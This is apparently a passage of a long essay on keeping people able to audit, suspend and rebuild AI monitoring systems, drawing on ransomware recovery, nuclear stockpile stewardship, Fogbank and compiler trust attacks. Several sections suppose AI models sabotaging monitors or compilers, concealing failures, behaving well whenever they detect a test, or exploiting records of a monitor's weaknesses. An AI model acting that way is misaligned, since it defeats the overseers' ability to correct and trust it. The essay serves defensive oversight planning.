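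Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with 170 plants, lost its computers to ransomware in March 2019. *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019) describes how employees worked with pen and paper for the first few days. Production lines stopped at some plants, while others switched to manual operation. Retired workers who knew the old paper system volunteered to come back. The attack cost the company about $71 million. Microsoft, which helped with the recovery, published this account, so it may be more favourable to those involved than an independent one. Still, it suggests that Norsk Hydro's ability to work without computers came partly from retired workers, who had no duty to return and will become less able to as they age.

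In both cases people fell back on equipment they could work by hand. Software, like a circuit breaker, has a manual mode only if its makers build one in, so the company needs a way to suspend agents without going through the monitor or any other AI-written program. At the crudest, staff could cut the agents' network connection. They should practise this, in some drills without the chat system and dashboards they would expect to use, because the attackers in Ukraine attacked the tools for recovery as well as the grid.

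SANS and E-ISAC recommend rehearsing how to cut off remote access and isolate control systems. They also recommend training on different scenarios, since the next attacker may deliberately do something different from the last one.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

Organisations that depend on AI faced an unplanned switch-off on 12 June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports that officials gave the company a 90-minute deadline and had not told it beforehand that they considered the export of Fable a security threat. The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic turned them off for everyone. They came back on 1 July, 19 days later.

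One customer, Cosmic, whose software runs AI agents for its clients, reports in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) that it automatically moved every agent using Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Its clients did not have to do anything. No organisation appears to have published an account of going back to human work, and few would have needed to go back. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, noted that all of Anthropic's other models remained available and that Fable 5 had been out for only three days. It advised building systems that can change models easily. Steptoe, a law firm, similarly advised against letting anything critical depend on a single tool.

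For an outage, this is good advice and much cheaper than keeping people in practice. It helps less when the problem is distrust. If the company with the silent monitor suspected that an Anthropic model had tampered with the monitor, moving to another Anthropic model would not resolve that suspicion. The episode also shows that warning can be as short as ninety minutes, which is enough time to change a setting but not to teach anybody to read logs.

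### What a human-only red team must do without

Drills show whether people would notice a failure and cope with it. To find out whether the monitor itself is sound, the company can use a human-only red team, which attacks or inspects the monitor for flaws without using AI. AI can still influence the result through the team's tools, its documents and the data it compares the monitor against, even if chatbots are banned from the room.

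A red team should exclude any tool that might share the fault the team is looking for, such as the program that displays the logs. If an AI model wrote that program, it could hide the same type of entry that the monitor skips, and the two systems would appear to agree. In Ukraine, the attackers worked through the operators' own control software and tried to stop the dispatchers from seeing what was happening. The team can still use computers. An ordinary text search, for example, is old, simple and very unlikely to share a fault with the monitor.

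An inspector who relies on the designer's documents can inherit the designer's mistakes. If the model that wrote the monitor also wrote its specification, the code may match the specification and both may be wrong. The team should therefore write down what the monitor ought to catch before reading the AI's description of what it does catch. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures, and recommend checking an agent's account of its work against the raw record of its actions.

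That record must also be trustworthy. If the logging software drops an entry, even a careful reader will miss it. The company needs a second record, perhaps from network equipment that neither the agents nor the monitor can alter. It also needs a set of commands that people themselves have classified as safe or dangerous. For industrial systems, SANS and E-ISAC recommend locking away known-good copies of control logic and device software, along with digital fingerprints of software installers, which show whether anyone has changed the installers. The company should make such copies of its monitor while it still trusts the monitor.

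### When people and AI make the same mistake

Even with separate tools, a person and an AI model can overlook the same fault. Gan and Gan added the squared d′ scores of the staff and the checker on the assumption that their evidence was independent. They also cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods in which a person and a machine observe partly correlated evidence. If a and b are the two d′ scores, and ρ is the correlation between the random errors in their evidence, the best possible combination has a squared d′ of

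(a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²)

In Gan and Gan's example, the checker alone would catch 80.4% of errors. Adding the staff raises this to 91.1% if their evidence is independent of the checker's, but the formula gives only 81.5% if the correlation is 0.5. As a second opinion, the same staff then add about one percentage point instead of eleven, though they would be just as useful as before if the checker went down.

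Human reviewers and AI models miss some of the same errors. A misleading comment in the code can deceive both, and a reviewer who reads the AI's verdict first may stop looking where it found nothing. A second AI model may share even more of the first model's errors, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Training on human approval could add to the problem. If reviewers reject the mistakes they notice and training removes those, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people overlook. Mitchell and colleagues did not test this, but it is an inference from the feedback loop they describe. It suggests using auditors who don't routinely approve agents' work, and keeping the auditors' findings out of the training data.

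The company can roughly estimate how many faults remain undiscovered by having the human-only team and an AI-assisted team search separately, then comparing their lists. Suppose the human-only team finds 20 faults and the AI-assisted team finds 60, with 12 on both lists. The AI-assisted team found 12 of the other team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all faults, the total is 100. The two lists contain 68 different faults, which leaves about 32 undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If the teams share blind spots, the true number is higher, so 32 is better read as a minimum. The estimate works only if the human-only team finishes its list before it sees the other one.

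### Checking work that people could not do

The main objection to human-only checking is that people inspect less well and more slowly than AI. Anthropic's automated reviewer can catch bugs that people have missed, and Nolan reports that the company says its Mythos-class models have superhuman hacking skills. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that people struggle to oversee agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, especially when many agents interact. Where AI has superseded human inspectors, practice will not enable a red team to follow the AI monitor's reasoning. The company may also replace the code before the team has finished reading it.

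The objection holds when the goal is to find as many ordinary bugs as possible. A company with that goal should use AI, and should not make its red team work without it all the time. But a weak reviewer with different blind spots can help more than another strong one with the same blind spots. Suppose 5% of faults fall in a blind spot that all the AI reviewers share, and each reviewer independently misses 20% of the rest. Three AI reviewers together miss 5.8% of all faults. Adding a fourth reduces that to 5.2%, while adding a human-only team that catches just 30% of faults of every kind reduces it to 4.0%. With these invented numbers, the human team is a better addition than the fourth AI as long as it catches more than about 11% of faults.

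The argument fails under full supersession, where people catch nothing in the shared blind spot. It is also weaker if AI reviewers from different developers have different blind spots, since a company could then get independent evidence without people. A company can test whether its human-only team adds anything by giving it planted faults that the AI reviewers have missed. If the team does no better than chance, its approval of that part of the system is worthless, and the company should stop asking for it.

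Judging a result can also take much less skill than producing it. Somebody who doesn't know how the monitor works can still feed it a command that steals a password and see whether it raises an alarm. Amazon researchers used this kind of outside testing on Fable 5 and, within two days of its release, found a way around safeguards that Anthropic had called robust. They may well have used AI tools, so their result supports outside testing in general but doesn't show that it works without AI. Such tests also cover only the attacks that people think of, and a monitor that a model had deliberately sabotaged might work properly whenever it detected a test.

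When people cannot check a design, they can refuse to depend on it. Bainbridge suggested making the computer work in a way that people could follow. A company could do this without giving up its best AI monitor by adding a small program with fixed rules that blocks access to passwords and suspends any agent that tries to get them. A few engineers could read the whole program. The AI monitor could raise further alarms but could not overrule the program or change its code. The fixed rules would miss subtle attacks and sometimes stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong, but part of the protection would not depend on trusting an AI model.

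Fixed rules can also help when agents act too fast for people to read every command. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that emergency switches and rollbacks may be useless once an agent has done something irreversible. People can require agents to wait for approval before the few kinds of action that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database. Mitchell and colleagues recommend limits of this sort partly because they save people's attention for decisions that need it. The delays reduce the benefit of using agents, as *Regulating AI Agents* warns. If the list of actions grows too long, reviewers will go back to approving requests without reading them.

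Mitchell and colleagues also consider whether better explanations from the AI would make its work checkable. They agree that explanations help, but note that they can be wrong and that people may trust a system more because it offers them. A red team can guard against this by predicting how part of the monitor will handle new commands, which its members should be able to do if they understand that part. If they can't, the company should treat that part as unaudited, however clear the explanation sounded, and give it no power to suspend the simple rules.

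## Nuclear stockpile stewardship as a model

Since the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, its weapons designers have had to judge whether ageing warheads would still work, and they cannot detonate one to check. The government's stockpile stewardship programme is an elaborate attempt to preserve expert judgement that designers used to develop through testing.

### What the tests taught

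Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two design laboratories, are responsible for the nuclear part of each warhead, and a third laboratory, Sandia, engineers most of the rest. During the Cold War they designed a device, exploded it under the Nevada desert, learned from the result and started on the next one. *Representing Time* (2002), which draws on the anthropologist Laura McNamara's fieldwork at Los Alamos, describes how this cycle also trained people. A test took between six months and five years to prepare. Newcomers worked on it beside experienced staff and absorbed skills and intuitions that nobody had written down. Warheads usually served for 15 to 20 years before a newer design replaced them, so there was always another test to prepare.

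The tests also showed whose judgement deserved trust. The laboratories could not afford to test one design often enough to calculate its reliability, so the military relied on the designers' record of building devices that worked. In McNamara's *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), a senior designer points out that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but designers had only the tests. He asked "who certifies the experts" now, and who would certify their replacements.

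The last US nuclear test took place on 23 September 1992, and a testing moratorium began on 1 October. The laboratories still had to certify every year that the weapons were safe and reliable. From 1993 to 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left.

### The argument that weapons could be "uninvented"

Three years into the moratorium, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that designing a bomb depends on tacit knowledge as well as equations and drawings. If design stops and no new generation learns from the old one, they wrote, nuclear weapons will have been uninvented in an important though qualified sense. A country that wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the work rather than simply copy it. They thought a test ban alone might cause some of this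 loss.

Part of their evidence came from interviews with weapons designers, summarised in *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons* (Buffett, 2013), a student paper at the US Air War College. Several designers called their work an art. Even a newcomer with a physics background needed about five years to become useful and ten to count as fully experienced. Designers used computer programs, known as codes, to predict how a device would behave, but they needed judgement to know which parts of a code to trust. Even experts with good codes relied on tests to correct them. The United States needed an average of six test explosions for each new model, and France reported needing up to 22.

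The rest of the evidence was historical. In June 1945, Soviet spies supplied detailed descriptions, sketches and measurements of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union did not test its own until 1949. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, took 23 months. British scientists who had worked on parts of it took five years to copy the plutonium bomb, and they had to fill gaps between the explosive pieces with PVC tape.

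These delays can't be attributed to missing know-how alone, because the Soviet Union also had to build reactors and make plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. In a US experiment in the 1960s, a few young physicists with no weapons experience produced a credible bomb design from public information, which suggests that design knowledge is easier to recover than the interviews imply. The designers also had some reason to stress what only they could do, since opponents of a test ban had long argued that expertise depended on testing. Buffett reports that MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves reached no firm conclusion about how much of the necessary knowledge is tacit.

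People who want to abolish nuclear weapons may see the erosion of tacit knowledge as an advantage. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes it among the steps that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

### The anthropologists' reply

Nearly fifteen years after the last test, McNamara found the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy". Many of the most experienced designers had left, but nobody was openly challenging the arsenal's credibility, and Los Alamos was recruiting again. In McNamara's account, people produce knowledge by working together on a problem, and it does not simply run out like a stored supply. With a mission, generous funding and new tools, the laboratories could develop a different kind of expertise from the one testing had produced.

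Hugh Gusterson, another anthropologist, reached a similar conclusion about Livermore in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* (2015). Newcomers had served their apprenticeship and designers had earned their rank through testing, but Livermore had since found other ways to do both. He was also struck that within a decade the laboratory had gone from insisting that testing was essential to insisting that it wasn't.

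The anthropologists show that a community of experts can survive losing its central form of practice, but not that its new members judge warheads correctly, which fieldwork could hardly establish. They also wrote while people who had run tests were still working. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) expected the number of laboratory scientists and engineers with hands-on experience of weapons design and testing to reach zero "in the next decade or so". MacKenzie and Spinardi's prediction was about what happens after that, so it is only now becoming possible to test it properly.

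### How stewardship works

The programme began as a bargain. In May 1993, according to Gusterson, the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, invited the laboratory directors to Washington to argue for more tests in front of three physicists who opposed further testing. The meeting went badly for the directors, and on the second afternoon one of them volunteered that the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without testing if they received the same resources as before.

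The work starts with surveillance, in which staff examine weapons and test their parts for signs of ageing. The average warhead was built or last refurbished about 28 years ago, according to the Department of Energy's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*. If staff find a void or swelling in a material, the designers have to decide whether it matters.

To do that, they run simulations on some of the world's most powerful computers, using codes they have checked against records of the old tests. Experiments supply data on separate parts of the problem. Researchers use a machine at Los Alamos to study how a weapon's core implodes, and a giant laser at Livermore, the National Ignition Facility, to study fusion. About 1,000 feet underground, they experiment on plutonium without causing a nuclear explosion. HSToday reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes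 for Congress, thinks the data behind the models needs updating. New X-ray equipment for the underground experiments should help.

Designers then compare the margin, meaning how far they expect the weapon's performance to exceed the required minimum, with how wrong that estimate might be. Suppose a part must deliver at least 100 units of energy and the designers expect 130, a margin of 30. The part is acceptable if their estimate could be off by 10, but if it could be off by 40, the part could fall short of the minimum. Deciding how wrong the estimate could be takes judgment, and an inexperienced designer could misjudge it without noticing. If a part has deteriorated too far, a life-extension programme replaces or refurbishes it.

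Finally, the design laboratories check each other. The National Academies estimate that each of the three laboratories takes part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year. Los Alamos and Livermore use different codes and different equations for how plutonium behaves. In a process that began in 2008, a team at one laboratory models the other's weapons with its own tools and reports directly to the other's director. Since 2003, the law has required red teams to challenge the annual assessments.

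The two laboratories tend to trust an answer that they both reach by different methods. But agreement means less if both make the same mistakes, as with a reviewer and an AI checker. Staff now move between the laboratories, and officials have encouraged them to share codes and methods. Some observers worry that this will make the laboratories less independent, and the National Academies advised the directors to watch for a loss of independence on review panels.

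### Archives and apprenticeships

The laboratories also tried to save what the older generation knew. Los Alamos scanned documents into electronic archives, and Sandia videotaped groups of experts talking about past projects and indexed the recordings. McNamara watched one retiree annotate data from a 1980s test. He told her, "This is all in my head," and he was writing it down because someone without test experience might not know what could have distorted the data.

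McNamara doubted that the archives would achieve much on their own. A memo written for a test made sense to people preparing that test, but a later reader who has never prepared a test may not know how to use it. A 1999 magazine article also warned that a searchable database of weapons knowledge would be an ideal target for spies, and the laboratories never built it.

Training that brought generations together seemed to work better. In the late 1990s, senior designers at Los Alamos started a two-year course for new designers that ended in a thesis and an oral defence before experienced designers. The senior designers taught the physics along with stories of failed designs and how colleagues had rescued them. One young physicist on the course, who worked closely with two senior designers, told McNamara, "I'm learning the lore." At Sandia, about a dozen junior engineers at a time spent a year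 learning how the laboratory's work fitted into the wider weapons programme.

McNamara observed enthusiasm and a sense of belonging, which are not measures of skill. None of the laboratories committed to a comprehensive programme for passing on knowledge, and in the late 1990s a commission set up by Congress criticised the Department of Energy for not having one. Buffett later concluded that neither Livermore's working environment nor its data system encouraged people to pass on tacit knowledge.

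### Building prototypes for practice

By 2015 the National Academies considered the laboratories' peer review "healthy and robust" but were deeply concerned about design. Since 1992, no competition had taken a new nuclear design from a blank page to an engineering prototype. Staff had produced designs on computers, which gave them good practice in analysis, but they did not have to make the parts and find out whether any were impractical. Work at the laboratories' experimental facilities did not exercise the full set of design skills either.

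The National Academies recommended a series of competitions in which teams would design and build a prototype and test it without a nuclear explosion, on the clear understanding that it would never enter the arsenal. They also wanted the rival teams to criticise each other's work before presenting it to officials. In an earlier competition, for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, the teams produced innovative designs but had no chance to criticise each other's work first, which caused deep resentment.

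Congress has written a similar aim into law. The U.S. Code's *Stockpile responsiveness program*, as amended in December 2025, requires the government to "continually exercise" every capability needed to conceive, design, certify, produce and deploy a nuclear weapon. The programme has to pass knowledge and direct experience from one generation of designers and engineers to the next. It is supposed to demonstrate these abilities through work such as prototypes, flight tests and plans for certifying a weapon without a nuclear test. An earlier version of the law, *50 U.S.C. § 2538b*, called for such demonstrations only "periodically".

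The law states the programme's purpose, but there is little public evidence of how well it works. GAO does not appear to have published an audit of it. In a 2021 report on the whole weapons complex, GAO called for a comprehensive assessment of the capabilities the complex has and needs, because planners working on one project at a time had missed interdependencies. A good start would be to count how many younger designers have taken a device to prototype, and how many design errors they discovered only when they built it.

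Such practice can also be hard to distinguish from weapons development. In 1998, Sandia engineers planned a flight test of a guidance system for a nuclear bomb. Managers described the test as an exercise to hone designers' skills, but critics accused the laboratory of getting around congressional limits on weapons design, and Sandia dropped the project.

The distinction matters less now that the government is ordering new weapons. In late 2024, GAO counted seven weapon programmes under way, and the Department of Energy (2024) listed a new warhead, the W93, among its plans. Sandia National Laboratories' *Rapid Capabilities* describes a team formed in 2025 that designs and demonstrates prototypes and aims to cut the time needed to field a weapon from ten years to between three and five. This work gives designers the kind of practice the National Academies wanted. But a team hurrying to deliver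 a weapon may give the difficult parts to whoever already does them best, so the people who most need to learn could get less practice than they would in a training project.

Making a weapon also requires a production line, and the country lost its line for plutonium cores even though it kept good designers. The factory that produced most of the cores in today's arsenal closed in 1992, and Los Alamos has only partly restored that capability, as the physicist Schwitters notes. The government now plans to produce at least 80 cores a year.

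### Whether the designers' judgement is still good

The weapons have passed their annual assessments, and designers told Gusterson they were highly confident in them because the experiments and codes gave consistent results and the designers agreed with one another. This is consistent with good judgement, but also with everyone sharing the same mistaken assumption. Only a nuclear test could show directly which is true, and the programme exists to avoid testing.

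The National Ignition Facility provided a rare chance to compare predictions with results. A 2012 government report said that its experiments were producing less energy than the codes had predicted. Its former director had expected it to achieve ignition, getting more energy out than the laser put in, by late 2012, but it first did so in December 2022. The episode shows that capable people with excellent computers can be confident and mistaken. In 1995 a senior designer had told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a code is like a drunk driver, wrongly sure of his own judgement. The episode doesn't show that designers' judgements about warheads are wrong, because fusing a tiny capsule with a laser is a different problem from exploding a warhead, and designers can check their warhead codes against the old tests.

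The laboratories could test for this by giving younger designers the plans for old tests, including some that failed, and having them predict the results before seeing them. The country carried out more than a thousand tests, so there is plenty of material. The scores would somewhat overstate the designers' skill, because their codes already fit those tests, but they would still show whether newcomers can recognise a design that will fail. The laboratories may keep such scores, but they do not appear to have published any.

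Without a measure of this kind, much of the public evidence is testimony from people with something at stake. Laboratory managers need to show that stewardship works, and the older specialists who warned McNamara about lost knowledge were also watching their own expertise lose status. Scheber (2025), in an analysis for the National Institute for Public Policy, writes that critical skills have atrophied because life-extension work exercises only a few of them at a time. His diagnosis agrees with that of the National Academies, but it also supports his proposed remedy, more warhead development, which some people want for other reasons. The evidence shows that the United States has kept a working community of weapons experts, but it is unknown whether the newer ones are as good as those who learned from tests.

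### Where the comparison with AI holds

The problem of training successors carries over well, because junior engineers whose coding is now done by AI are in much the same position as designers who joined after the tests ended. A company could borrow several of the laboratories' remedies. It could pair new reviewers with engineers who used to build monitors by hand, and make them defend an audit in front of those engineers. It could have some staff build a small monitor that will never go into service. It could also let its human-only and AI-assisted teams criticise each other's findings after both have finished searching the real monitor for faults.

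Another idea comes from the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which the US government never built. It would have had margins wide enough for people to certify it without a nuclear test. Officials described this as a shift towards designing warheads they could certify, instead of certifying whatever they had already built. Putting a short program with fixed rules in front of the AI monitor follows the same logic, because reviewers don't need such fine judgement when a system leaves plenty of room for error.

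AI companies can also test their systems, an advantage the weapons laboratories have lost. A reviewer can try an attack on a copy of the monitor and learn the result within hours, while a designer in the 1980s might have waited years. In this respect the reviewer is more like an engineer at Sandia, which can still test its non-nuclear components. But a company cannot fully test how its monitor will cope with a future, more capable model, or with one that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. In those cases the company has to rely on judgement, as weapons designers do.

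### Where it breaks down

Stewardship has a single customer, the US government, which pays for it and requires an assessment every year. No rival can offer the government a cheaper arsenal by dispensing with its experts. Los Alamos and Livermore do compete, but the government funds both so that each can check the other. A company selling AI has many customers, few of whom can see whether it keeps a reserve of human reviewers, and its competitors may not keep one.

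Secrecy helps the laboratories in some ways. McNamara describes how getting a security clearance and learning to keep secrets turned newcomers into committed members of the weapons community. Few other employers need weapons scientists' most specialised knowledge, whereas a skilled software engineer can change jobs. But secrecy also means that outsiders can seldom check the laboratories' claims. The archive problem would be worse for an AI company, because a model trying to evade the company's monitor could use a full record of the monitor's weaknesses. The company would have to keep that record from its models, including the ones that help its engineers search their documents.

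The biggest difference between warheads and AI systems is how fast they change. For most of the period since 1992, the laboratories looked after a small set of existing designs, seven of them by 2006, that aged over decades. A test result from 1985 still describes the same physics, whereas knowledge of last year's AI monitor, or of the agents it watched, may be of little use. An AI system might also hide its defects on purpose, which a warhead cannot do.

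Even with such a stable product, some experts thought that stewardship relied too much on judgement. Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer who had argued for ending the tests, wanted the country to replace old warheads with identical copies of proven designs. Under stewardship, each refurbishment instead changes the weapons a little, and experts have to judge whether each change is safe. A company could follow Kidder's advice for the simplest parts of its control infrastructure, such as the switch that cuts off an agent's network access. People could audit that switch once and then leave it unchanged, but they could not do the same for the whole monitor, because new agents will find new ways to misbehave.

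### More reliance on computers

Stewardship gave designers much better computer codes but took away the test explosions that used to show when a code was wrong. It did not teach them to manage without machines. One designer told McNamara that he and his colleagues were no longer designers but "assessors", who analysed defects in weapons that other people had invented. Scheber calls the weapons community "overly dependent on computer simulation" and wants more experiments, so that inexperienced designers can push a design to its limits and develop judgement.

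A company that copied the programme closely might therefore have reviewers who are very good at interpreting AI-written analyses of the monitor but unable to check those analyses when they distrust them. Weapons designers who doubt a simulation code can compare it with the other laboratory's code, with an experiment or with the records of the old tests. The reviewers would need independent evidence too. They would also need regular practice in using it with the AI switched off, and stewardship was never designed to provide practice without machines.

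## Exercises in rebuilding without AI

A reconstruction exercise can supply some of that practice. People rebuild a system or component from specified materials without AI, and someone else tests whether it works. The company with the silent monitor would need this ability if it stopped trusting all of its AI-written control infrastructure at once.

Nobody seems to have published an account of people rebuilding AI control infrastructure, or any other software, with AI deliberately excluded. In the closest recent work, AI agents do the rebuilding. But people have tried to recover a weapon design, a manufacturing process, a chain of software tools and a dead power grid from limited materials. None of them was preparing for the loss of AI, but a software team would face some of the same difficulties.

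### What the organisers have to decide

Before an exercise starts, the organisers have to decide what the team must build, which tools and documents it may use, who is on it, how long it has and what counts as success. An instruction such as "Rebuild the monitor" leaves all of this open. If the team may copy the old code, the exercise shows little about whether it could manage without that code. Passing the tests also shows little if the team wrote them itself, since it will probably pass its own tests.

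Some tests of AI agents use strict rules that would also suit exercises for people. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), agents had to build a working program from a specification and three worked examples, and could not install existing versions of it. The researchers graded the results with hidden checks that they had first calibrated on a reference system. *SWE-Recreation* (2026) gave agents no specification. They could only use a running application through its screens, and the researchers graded their copies of 54 applications on 1,446 hidden requirements, about 27 for each. When an agent failed to build a function, the researchers also estimated whether it had ever come across that function. In a human exercise, the same estimate would separate people who did not know what the program was supposed to do from people who knew but could not write the code.

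Design documents may help less than organisers expect. Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026), in *The Code of Theseus*, had AI models write such documents from the code of existing software, then had an agent rebuild 29 libraries. In some runs the agent got only a statement of purpose, and in others it also got the requirements and the architecture. The rebuilt libraries passed about a third of the hidden tests either way. The extra documents mainly made the libraries' internal structure more like the original's. People may use documents better than this agent did, but resemblance to the original design is still poor evidence that a rebuilt system works.

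### Designing a bomb from the library

Long before AI agents, the Livermore weapons laboratory ran an exercise with similarly strict rules. In the Nth Country Experiment, which began in spring 1964, young physicists new to weapons designed a bomb from public information. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US documents, reports that two physicists started, a third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left in 1966. The laboratory had expected the work to take one year, but the final draft was not ready until December 1966, after about three person-years of work.

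The physicists could communicate only in writing with the committee that oversaw them, because an expert's raised eyebrow might have hinted that they were on the wrong track. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), when the physicists wanted to run a test, they wrote a description of it, and an intermediary passed this to anonymous bomb designers who calculated the result.

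A Livermore weapons designer told the team that their design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. But nobody built it, and the physicists assumed that their imaginary country would have the factories and the nuclear material, which are the larger obstacles. Experienced designers had also given them calculated answers, which were probably more reliable than a newcomer's own first experiments would have been.

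A design can satisfy capable people and still fail. Dennis recounts in *The Less Apparent Component*, an article in a CIA journal, that when Livermore was new, its designers had access to all of Los Alamos's written knowledge, yet their first two test devices fizzled. The designers were deliberately trying unfamiliar designs, so their failure does not mean that the Nth Country design would have failed too. But it shows why a reconstruction exercise should end with something running wherever possible, which is much easier with software than with a bomb.

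The choice of people also limits how far the result generalizes. The physicists were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs, and the weapons designer who edited their report doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. The physicists also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the Manhattan Project scientists had not known. A team rebuilding a monitor would have the same advantage.

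The physicists could choose between two kinds of weapon and picked the harder one, partly because they found it a more appealing problem. Two reviewers commented that a small country's government might have cared more about quick results. Engineers could easily make a similar choice with a monitor, so the organisers should decide how ambitious the target is.

### Making Fogbank again

The US government ran into trouble that no paper exercise would have revealed when it had to restart production of a material it had once made routinely. The material, codenamed Fogbank, goes into the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the government made it in the 1980s, stopped in the 1990s and dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. By 2000, when the government began planning to refurbish the warheads, almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had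 left, and there were few records of the process.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge, saw the danger and made a sensible plan. It would open a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant during construction, and develop a substitute that was cheaper and easier to make. But the factory opened about a year late, and the agency moved the pilot plant's money to other programmes for a time. It also dropped the substitute because it was confident of making Fogbank again, even though it had learned from an earlier warhead that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

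In March 2007 the agency discovered problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the agency finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million, more than a third of the total, to keep an idle assembly plant ready.

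In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied losing the recipe but said it had to create a production line from scratch, without many of the people who had built the original. The Center itself blamed bad management and saw no proof of missing expertise. GAO gives this view some support, because it found that the delay in opening the factory almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead. The $69 million is therefore not a clean measure of the cost of lost knowledge.

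Still, the recipe seems to have been incomplete. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That’s So Secret Nobody Can* cites a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal reporting that the process reconstructed from old records made a purer material than the original. The engineers had to change the process to restore the level of impurity the warhead needed, and they would have approved the wrong material if they had tested only for purity.

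Someone who rebuilds a monitor could make the same mistake. Suppose the old monitor never clears its memory of earlier commands. That may be the only reason it catches an agent that steals a password one character at a time over several days, but a careful engineer would take it for a fault and fix it.

More complete records reduce the risk. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still draws on records from Rocky Flats, a closed factory whose staff documented every process in making plutonium cores. Even with these records, the country had to restore the production line.

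### A compiler that hides its own changes

Anyone who rebuilds software has to trust the tools used to build it. People write programs as source code, which other people can read. A compiler translates this into an executable, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. The compiler is itself a program, and most compilers are written in the language they translate, so engineers use an old copy of a compiler to make the next one.

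An Air Force study described this loop as a security problem in 1974, and the computer scientist Ken Thompson made it famous in 1984. An attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret way in whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. The attacker also makes the compiler add both alterations whenever it compiles its own source code. The attacker can then delete every trace from the source code. Engineers who read that code will find nothing wrong, but if they recompile it with the altered compiler, they will get another altered compiler.

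If an AI model had tampered with the company's compiler in this way, a team could write a flawless monitor by hand and still end up with a compromised one.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for such tampering that needs a second, independent compiler. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler was supposedly built from its own source code by an earlier copy, itself built from the same source. The tester compiles this source code with the independent compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. The tester compares the result of this second compilation with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

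The version from the first step will not match the suspect compiler, because two compilers seldom generate the same machine instructions. But if neither compiler contains a hidden addition, that version and the suspect compiler implement the same source code and should produce identical output from the same input. The result of the second step should therefore match the suspect compiler exactly. If the suspect compiler contains a hidden addition and the independent one does not, the comparison will fail.

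A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source code, so people still have to read the source code for faults. A mismatch can also have a harmless cause, such as a compiler that doesn't produce the same file every time. Wheeler therefore recommends first repeating the original build to see whether it gives the same executable. He found that it often didn't, in some cases because organisations hadn't recorded everything needed to repeat the build. The test worked on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used in industry, and a small compiler with a deliberate hidden alteration. The independent compiler has only one job to do, so it can be very slow, and people could write a simple one themselves.

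Wheeler's test covers the compiler but not every other tool that touches a program. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, tampered with a tool that removes unneeded information from finished programs. They then built a complete installer for NixOS, a version of the Linux operating system, from unaltered source code. All but one of the 3,791 programs they could run from the command line carried the alteration, and no functional test failed. The exception was the web browser Firefox, whose build skipped the tampered tool. Wheeler's test would have missed the attack because the same tool would have processed both sides of the comparison. A human-only rebuild has the same weakness if it replaces the obvious AI-written tools but keeps an obscure one.

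### Starting from a program that people can read

Bootstrappable builds reduce the number of ready-made executables that people have to trust. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how the developers of GNU Guix, a free system for building and installing software, traced more than 22,000 packages back to a single 357-byte program. A byte holds about one letter, so the program is no longer than a short paragraph. Its source code is a commented list of two-digit codes, each standing for one byte, so a patient person with a manual for the processor can check all of it by hand.

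The small program builds a slightly more capable one, which builds the next, and so on up to a simple compiler. That compiler builds Mes, which includes a basic C compiler and depends on about 5,000 lines of simple code. The developers use Mes to build a small but more complete C compiler, then an old version of GCC, and then newer versions. At each step they use only tools they have already built from readable source code.

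The chain still has gaps. Guix ran the first builds with another ready-made program of about 25 megabytes, more than 70,000 times the size of the seed. The developers had not yet dealt with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and a tampered processor could defeat the whole effort. People also have to read the source code at every step, or an attacker can put the fault there.

This is probably the best example of people deliberately rebuilding software from almost nothing. But enthusiasts did it over several years, not as a timed exercise, so it is weak evidence about lead time. The developers found that programmers had known much of the technique in the early 1990s and since forgotten it. Newer tools had also made the job harder. Since 2013, for example, building GCC has required a compiler for a second language, C++, so the developers have to build older versions of GCC first.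 An AI company could likewise lose the ability to rebuild without AI if it let its simplest safety program depend on a library that only its AI tools can build.

### Restarting a dead power grid

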